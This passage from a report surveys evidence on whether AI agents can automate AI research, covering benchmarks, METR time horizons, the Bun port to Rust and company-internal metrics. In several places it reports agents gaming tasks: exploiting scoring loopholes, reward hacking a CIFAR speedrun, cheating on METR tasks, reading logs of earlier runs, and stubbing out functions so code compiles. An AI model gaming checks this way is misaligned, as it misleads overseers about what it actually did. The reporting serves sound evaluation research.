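The human baseline is also very demanding, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. Most research projects, including most by good researchers, don't produce anything comparable. To learn how agents compare with ordinary researchers, Epoch AI would need to give several human teams the same assignment and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and some would probably fail too. The early results also cover only one target method. They are good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably produce a strong new training method on demand, but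 weaker evidence about how far they were from human performance.

### Post-training under a fixed budget

In other tests, an agent can use any method, old or new, to improve a model. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to post-train a small base model, which has only been pre-trained. The best agent in the original study averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Agents could do better than the developers on narrow tasks with a clear score. One agent raised a Google model's score on a test of using software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

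Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) compares 27 agents on four tasks with fixed budgets. (OpenAI has a separate measure with a similar name.) Vals AI converts each result to a scale where 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is a reference result and 1 is the theoretical best. The leading agent, which uses Claude Fable 5.2, averages about 0.38.

| Task | Starting point | Best agent | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
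| Compress Wikipedia text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.25 | 1.24, an existing program |
| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.37 | 0.82 | 0.85, a result from 2019 |
| Improve an AI grader (agreement) | 50% | 81.5% | 93.6%, two human graders |
| Post-train a model to answer finance questions (accuracy) | 35.4% | 44.5% | 59.4%, a stronger AI model |

The post-training task had the most surprising results. Agents had 30 hours, 16 GPUs, internet access and 27 sample questions. Seven of the 27 agents submitted a model that scored better than the one they started with, two submitted one that scored the same, and 18 submitted one that scored worse. Several of those 18 scored below 10%.

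Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions of the model, but neither gave better answers, so it submitted the original weights with better instructions. This raised the score to 40.0% and put it in fourth place. Claude Opus 5 reached 42.2% by improving the weights. It found that the model left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early searches, and it created training examples to fix this. It seems to have done well because it identified the problem before it trained anything.

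By contrast, *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents that post-trained a model as well as its developer had. The agents worked for 104 hours on a 4-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the work cost about $12,000 in total. Their version scored 48.2 on tests withheld from them, and Alibaba's own version scored 47.9.

Differences between the two tests partly explain their different results. *Athanor*'s agents had more than three times as long, and within hours they were sharing ideas and partly trained models. They also started from a raw base model, which standard methods improve greatly. The model in Vals AI's test could already use tools, and poorly done training could easily damage it. Within the first hour, all four of *Athanor*'s agents had settled on the same public collection of worked reasoning. The agents chose and combined existing material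 well, but they rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct.

### Speed records and the cost of progress

A developer's released model is a fixed target for agents to match. Another test is whether agents can improve on something that people are still improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, or an average of about 4.6% per record.

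METR used this contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated the cost of human work from interviews with two leading contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model. Both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

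Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. So in this contest the best agents were competitive with people for small improvements, but people were cheaper for larger ones. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

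The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* helps explain why agents fall behind at larger budgets by distinguishing shallow improvements from deep ones. Agents quickly find many small, shallow improvements, but once those run out, further progress depends on deep ones like Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters. The human contributors to the speedrun produced Muon, which cut training time by 21% in one step.

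AI4AI-Bench, from August 2026, targets these deeper changes. An agent gets one of ten frozen research codebases and four hours on a GPU, and must make a change that measurably improves the training algorithm. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that agents succeed sometimes but not reliably, and that the outcome depends heavily on how much thinking the testers allow. Most agents did not modify the core learning algorithm, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive improvement.

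The speedrun is also a small-scale test, and results from such tests may not carry over to large models. METR notes that what matters when training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies can run tests that outsiders can't, but they don't always publish enough for others to interpret the results. OpenAI's RSI Index covers work such as repairing research systems, speeding up GPU programs, running experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. According to Huxiu's overview, OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them.

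Without the formula, a rise of 16 points is hard to interpret. If the index were a plain average of five tests, for instance, the same rise could come from gaining 16 points on every test or 81 points on one. A score of 57.9% also doesn't mean that AI is 57.9% of the way to recursive improvement, since the index doesn't measure whether gains compound.

In Anthropic's best-known test, a model gets working code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and has to make it run faster. In about a year, the average speed-up rose from about 3x to 52x, which Claude Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

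The 52-fold speed-up is far larger than the 1.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting code. Anthropic's code leaves plenty of room for known improvements, whereas volunteers had spent almost two years removing waste from the speedrun. Research at a frontier company involves both kinds of code. New experimental code is often slow, so agents could save a lot of time there, but experts have spent years working on the main training system. In either case, making one program 52 times faster does not make research 52 times faster.

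OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks are more realistic than benchmark tasks, but the comparison over time is less controlled because researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve.

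### Open-ended research judged by experts

The tests above all have a score that an agent can try to raise, but much research begins with a question and no agreed measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on this kind of research using "shadow evaluations". Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper, without access to the paper itself. The researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. This method avoids leaked answers, and the reviewers know the question better than almost anyone.

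Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions from two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional GPU time, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The reviewers rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing so full of hedges that it was hard to tell what the agent had found. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

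The agents did all the engineering without help. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by how smoothly they used hundreds of GPU-hours. The agents' judgement was much weaker. According to the researchers' own account, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings.

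In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit to an approach too early, so they required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing. A second AI agent could waive the rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. The agents still settled on poor approaches too soon. The agents also used AI tools to review their drafts. These tools identified many of the same problems as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But when the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review.

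More money would probably not have helped. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

Two papers are a small sample. Reviewers who have answered a question themselves may also undervalue a different approach, and these reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work. They did find some minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed people beforehand, and the median forecast gave this outcome a 60% chance, so the agents' performance was close to expectations.

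The agents in this study are no longer the newest. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, which is mostly research about AI. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Original ideas and good ideas

Several studies have examined whether agents come up with anything new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analysed 252 agent solutions to AI research problems, taking the best of three attempts for each model and task. Most solutions combined established techniques. When agents departed from standard methods, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked. The few original solutions used familiar components in an unexpected way that suited the task, and did not come mainly from the highest-scoring models.

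A larger study found a similar pattern. More than 40 researchers let 936 AI agents choose their own hypotheses within broad themes and write one study each. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of recent papers by people. The agents' studies scored higher for rigour in blind comparisons, but this result is somewhat uncertain because reviews based only on a study's text often missed errors in the code behind it.

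*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It scored agents on "H-creativity", which usually means that an idea is new in history, not only new to the person who had it. An agent using GPT-5 scored higher on this measure than gold-medal human solutions in nine of ten machine-learning competitions. But an unusual solution is not necessarily a good one, and competitors have good reason to use methods that reliably work, so their solutions may look conventional.

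*When AI Designs AI* (2026) directly compares methods designed by AI agents with the best human results on six established tasks. Claude Opus, working in the coding tool Claude Code, beat the human result at recognising bird species and at identifying emotions in text. It lost on two tasks involving networks and two involving forecasts. Giving it examples of human methods improved its results on three tasks and worsened them on the other three, so, as in Epoch AI's test, knowing what people had done was not enough to ensure success.

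Even if agents have plenty of ideas, someone has to find the ones that work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that language models often produce ideas that look plausible but prove ineffective. It describes an automated system that implements and tests large numbers of such ideas. This replaces judgement with experimental results, but it is practical only when experiments need little time and compute.

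A test that needs fewer resources would ask models to predict the results of experiments. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave language models and human experts pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments. On questions about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and given access to earlier papers was right 64% of the time. The experts were right 49% of the time, and neither they nor models without the special training did better than chance. This suggests that models can partly learn research judgement, and that human experts may be worse at it than people assume. However, the experts were judging short descriptions of other people's ideas, which is different from choosing what to do next in a project they know well.

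It is unclear how much originality recursive improvement would need. *Athanor*'s agents matched a developer's post-training by combining known methods. If most progress at AI companies comes from combining known methods well, agents could speed it up a great deal without original ideas. If progress depends on occasional advances like Muon, the 20% figure matters more.

### Why the results diverge

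Agents do best when a computer can easily score every attempt, because they can make up for weak judgement by trying many times. In one Anthropic experiment, the task was to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and recover as much of the strong model's potential ability as possible. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

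The success did not carry over well. The best method recovered 94% on mathematics tasks but only 47% on code, and it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic acknowledges that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with. A test with a clear score can therefore overstate how useful an agent's discoveries will be, even if the agent follows the rules.

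Budgets also affect who appears to be ahead. On RE-Bench, agents did better than people when both had two hours, but people did better when both had 32. METR found a similar crossover when it measured budgets in money. Bespoke Labs ran agents on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each, and found that the ranking of the AI models also changed with the length of the test. Reporting results at only one budget can hide these changes. More experiments don't guarantee a better result. In Vals AI's language-model task, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the other agents, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and finished fourth.

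Leaked answers can make an agent look more inventive than it is. GPT-6 Astra did best in Epoch AI's test largely because it recalled the paper. Answers can also leak between runs of the same test. ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, found that agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts when these were left on the machine. Runs that use those logs are not independent, so ten successful runs may include only one in which the agent solved the problem itself.

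Reward hacking also distorts results. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to improve on the existing record of 1.98 seconds, but it also gamed the task. Stricter rules and hidden tests help, but testers usually have to read the agents' work to find out what happened. If Epoch AI had not done so, Fable 5's useless method would have counted as an improvement.

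Leading benchmarks also often reach saturation within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Tests with a clear score will probably saturate first, because companies can train on similar tasks. InnovationEval and shadow evaluations should stay useful longer, because testers can replace each paper with a newer one. But the new paper may be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score could reflect better agents or only an easier question. To tell which, testers would have to run each new generation of agents, along with older agents, on several papers that none of them has seen.

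## Size and length of coding work

Two of the milestones that researchers proposed in 2025 are writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code and completing a programming task that takes a person 40 hours. By November 2026, AI systems had arguably passed both. However, the best example of large-scale correct code is a translation of an existing program, and the 40-hour result depends heavily on how testers choose and score the tasks.

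### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused repeated crashes and leaks. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite Bun in Rust.

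In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, under Sumner's supervision (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner 2026). At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others checked the translation for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, because Sumner thought that whoever writes code is biased towards accepting it.

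None of the first draft worked. It had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed over the following days before turning to the failing tests. Sumner often had to correct the process. At one point the agents were undoing one another's work, and when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. He usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. The port had only one human engineer, but he had designed the original program and could tell when something was going wrong.

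Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has an interest in making the result look good. Some outside evidence suggests that the code works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released program.

### What "correct" meant

Sumner merged the new code once it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and chip. On Linux, there were about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they ran unchanged on the new version. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

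The tests still missed some mistakes. The port introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and then stopped working. For example, the original code stored file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had left a placeholder value of 64. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions.

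In July, the Rust code was about 780,000 lines long, with roughly one known regression for every 41,000 lines. If these regressions were scattered at random, a stretch of 10,000 lines would have about a 78% chance of containing none. That rate is impressive, but it excludes undiscovered mistakes and old bugs that the agents copied, and it describes the code after extensive testing and repair. If the professor who proposed the milestone meant 10,000 lines that were correct at the first attempt, the port falls far short.

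The professor's example, which Field and colleagues recorded, was also a rewrite, of PyTorch. PyTorch is far longer than 10,000 lines, so he presumably meant that a model reliable enough to write that many lines could also write the rest. By that standard, the port of Bun is close to what he had in mind. PyTorch might be harder to port, though, because a small numerical mistake might only make every model train slightly worse, whereas a mistake in Bun often causes a crash or a wrong answer that a test can catch.

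Translation also leaves out much of the work of designing a new program. The Zig code determined what each part of Bun should do and how the parts fitted together, and the tests checked whether the translation was right. Engineers who build a new training system have to make those decisions themselves, and may not know whether they chose well until they have trained a model. A second version of PyTorch wouldn't make AI models better unless it was faster or could do something new. But AI companies have a lot of old code to replace, and the port shows that AI can make a year-long project of this kind practical.

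Sumner estimated that the port would have taken people about three working years, or roughly 6,000 hours. This doesn't mean that Claude can do 6,000-hour tasks in the sense of the 40-hour milestone. The milestone comes from METR, which counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks, and much of the port was similar because it consisted of translating one file after another.

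### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.

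An AI agent then attempts each task six times. People and AI models check the attempts for cheating, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, since t ÷ h is then 1.

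Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with β = 1 and h = 2 hours passes through all four points, so the agent's time horizon is two hours. For a four-hour task, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

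### Half the time, or four times in five

A 50% success rate is low for work that people want to delegate, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. For GPT-5, this was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments (tdo, 2025). The model's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long.

These two numbers give a β of about 0.81. If a later model's curve had the same slope and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be 7.3 hours. An 80% horizon of 40 hours would require a 50% horizon of about 219 hours, which is another two and a half doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

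A 50% success rate may be enough where a company can automatically identify the successful attempts, as with Bun. If nobody notices the failures, they accumulate. If a project has five parts, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding is 3%. If each part has an 80% chance, it is 33%.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but at that level a few broken tasks could change that estimate completely.

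### Forecasting the 40-hour task

The scientist who proposed the 40-hour milestone put it about five doublings away, which implies a starting point of only 75 minutes. METR's published figure for GPT-5 was already nearly twice as high when the interviews took place. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes. The number of doublings from there is:

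log₂(2,400 minutes ÷ 214 minutes) ≈ 3.5

At four months each, this gives 14 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025. The table shows how much the date changes under different assumptions.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 minutes (METR's revised figure) | 4 months | 3.5 | October 2026 |
| 137 minutes (METR's first figure) | 4 months | 4.1 | December 2026 |
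| 75 minutes (implied by the scientist) | 4 months | 5 | Spring 2027 |
| 214 minutes | 7 months | 3.5 | August 2027 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered models released since 2019 but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The scientist used four months because he trusted the measurements from 2024 onwards more. He thought very short tasks were hard to time accurately.

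*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the early part of the trend. Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Some of the rapid growth while models were crossing that range may have come from the tasks rather than from better models. The problem seems smaller for the forecast from 214 minutes, because difficulty rises more steadily with length above half an hour.

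### Why it is hard to say when a model passed

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate greatly.

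For example, suppose a test includes ten 16-hour tasks and β is 0.8. If the model succeeds on six of them and that success rate sets the curve, its horizon is about 27 hours. If it succeeds on eight, its horizon is about 90 hours, so two tasks determine whether it has passed the 40-hour milestone.

Cheating makes these estimates much more uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, falls short of the milestone, while the other two easily exceed it. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 18 months of progress. None of the scoring rules is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt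 as a failure could understate its ability.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum post by ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. METR averages only successful human attempts, and taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92 hours, and the date of the milestone could move by almost five months either way. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizon is growing than of the month a model reached 40 hours.

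METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives its new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the simplest forecast in the table was off by about a month.

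So a model has probably passed the milestone, at least at 50% reliability. "About a working week" is too rough to show whether the model is above or below 40 hours, especially since the lengths of the added tasks are partly estimates. But if it fell just short and the trend continues, another model would pass within a few months.

### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI's records of its own research give a much shorter horizon. In October, its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A curve like METR's, drawn through the October rates at the midpoints of these two ranges, would cross 50% at a little over two hours.

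In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. Like Toner and colleagues, he argues that tests leave out messy work. METR largely agrees. It has found that agents do worse on such work, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

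Part of the gap comes from the way METR counts hours. Its human times are for people new to a project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and an employee who knows the code would finish sooner. If the employee needed only a fifth of the time, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take them eight hours. That is still well above two hours, so familiarity with the code probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

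In its November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

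By late 2026, models could do about a week's programming in METR's tests but still couldn't design a test that METR wanted to use. These results count against the view of one scientist interviewed in 2025 that a model very good at coding is already almost good enough at AI research. METR's staff may judge work in their own speciality strictly, and designing tests is only one kind of AI research. Even so, the length of coding tasks alone seems a poor predictor of when AI will be able to direct research.

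## Observation inside the companies: has progress sped up?

AI companies can observe things that outsiders can't easily test, such as what their researchers delegate to agents and how fast their unreleased models improve. Some of these observations measure activity, meaning how much work AI does. Others measure outcomes, and the most important one for recursive improvement is whether models are improving faster than before. A large rise in activity may change that outcome very little. For example, agents might let a company run twice as many experiments, but if researchers were already running the most promising ones, the extra experiments will yield much less than the earlier ones.

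Companies publish far more about activity than about outcomes. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people can still oversee the work. The table lists most of them, with the paper's estimate of the effort each would take.

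| Metric | What it could show | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Whether AI could take over the work | Low |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How much difference AI makes | High |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they are | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do | Moderate |
| Headcount, use of computing power, capital share | Whether machines are replacing people | Low |
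| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Where people rely on AI's judgement | Low |
| Lists of what AI may do | How much access AI systems have | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the work | Whether AI systems can be trusted | Moderate |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often mistakes got past people | Highest |

Most of these metrics can change for several reasons. For instance, the capital share of research spending (the part that goes on equipment such as chips instead of staff) would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more chips for training. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining metrics. If AI played a part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to measure safety research separately, because AI may speed it up less than other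 research.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders could meanwhile use public sources to estimate headcount and how much computing power companies use. Seven months later, Sarma and colleagues at RAND found that companies still had no systematic reporting of this kind. They also point out that research agents already have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems, which is a good reason to keep the lists of what AI may do.

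### How much work AI does

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. The figure excludes drafts that engineers discarded.

An 80% share doesn't show how much total output has changed. If engineers kept writing as much code as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, the company would produce five times as much new code. If Claude only replaced code that engineers used to write, the total would stay the same.

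Anthropic's figure for code per engineer helps distinguish these cases. According to Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for overall research productivity. He concluded that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

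A simple model shows why the answer could be near two. Suppose a researcher's output is code raised to the power a, multiplied by everything else raised to the power 1 − a. If a is one-third, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. This assumes that Claude writes code as concisely as a person would. If it uses twice as many lines for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold and the researcher's output rises by about 60%.

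Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. It counts work at a level it calls AL4, where people still supervise. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figures depend on how well AI can judge who led a piece of work.

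An index with a cut-off can also rise faster than the ability it measures. If many projects were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the company's work up to that level by August. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated the figures and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the rest of the work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 25% was.

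OpenAI measures its progress against a target rather than an index. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own assessment, it had achieved its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The milestone is therefore evidence that the system can do such work, but not that it can reliably finish a task without human help.

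OpenAI also measures agents' effort in workdays. By the time of the announcement, its research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. The ratio had been below one in June, so it had more than tripled in a few months. However, an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement.

Spending on agents varies widely. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. Over 250 working days that would come to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary, though OpenAI presumably pays less than a customer would. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, so averages may depend heavily on a small group of enthusiasts.

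OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into six phases of research. Use of agents rose across the phases between January and August, but they still rarely did high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This measure is closer to an outcome than agent-workdays are, but researchers had also gained access to more computing power, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

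One of OpenAI's figures illustrates why Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their computing power. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra-class models for safety reasons, and those models' chip allocation fell by about 59% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall. An outsider who heard only about the restrictions might have concluded that OpenAI's research had slowed much more than it had.

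### How much faster researchers say they are

Companies can also survey researchers about how much AI helps them, but people are surprisingly bad at judging their own uplift.

The best evidence that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed comes from a randomised trial by METR (2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers afterwards thought it had cut the time by about 20%.

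METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. These developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and the tools have improved a lot since, so the trial is poor evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026. It still gives good reason to doubt surveys that ask developers how much AI speeds them up, because these developers were wrong even about whether it was speeding them up or slowing them down.

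Repeating the trial gets harder as AI improves. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to do half their tasks without it, and those who still agree to take part may be the people it helps least. METR (2026) has since tried a survey, which it describes as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. METR asked separately about increases in speed and in value, which can be very different. If AI lets a researcher build a chart in one hour instead of ten, the task is done ten times faster, but the chart may be worth very little if the researcher wouldn't have bothered to make it without AI.

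The uplift that Anthropic's staff report has risen steeply:

- In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53. According to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones.
- A later group of heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a forum post by wunan.
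- For Claude Mythos, the reported uplift was about 4x.
- By October 2026, people using the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12x on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A mean well above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. If five people report 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.1x. The 12x figure is also an average, so it may not represent a typical researcher well.

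People may also mean different things by the same number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines 4x precisely. Suppose Anthropic could give up all AI assistance, and in exchange its technical staff could each do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. If the company would be indifferent between that offer and what it has now, the uplift is 4x. The offer speeds up meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding, so it is worth far more than coding four times as fast. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a 4x uplift in this sense.

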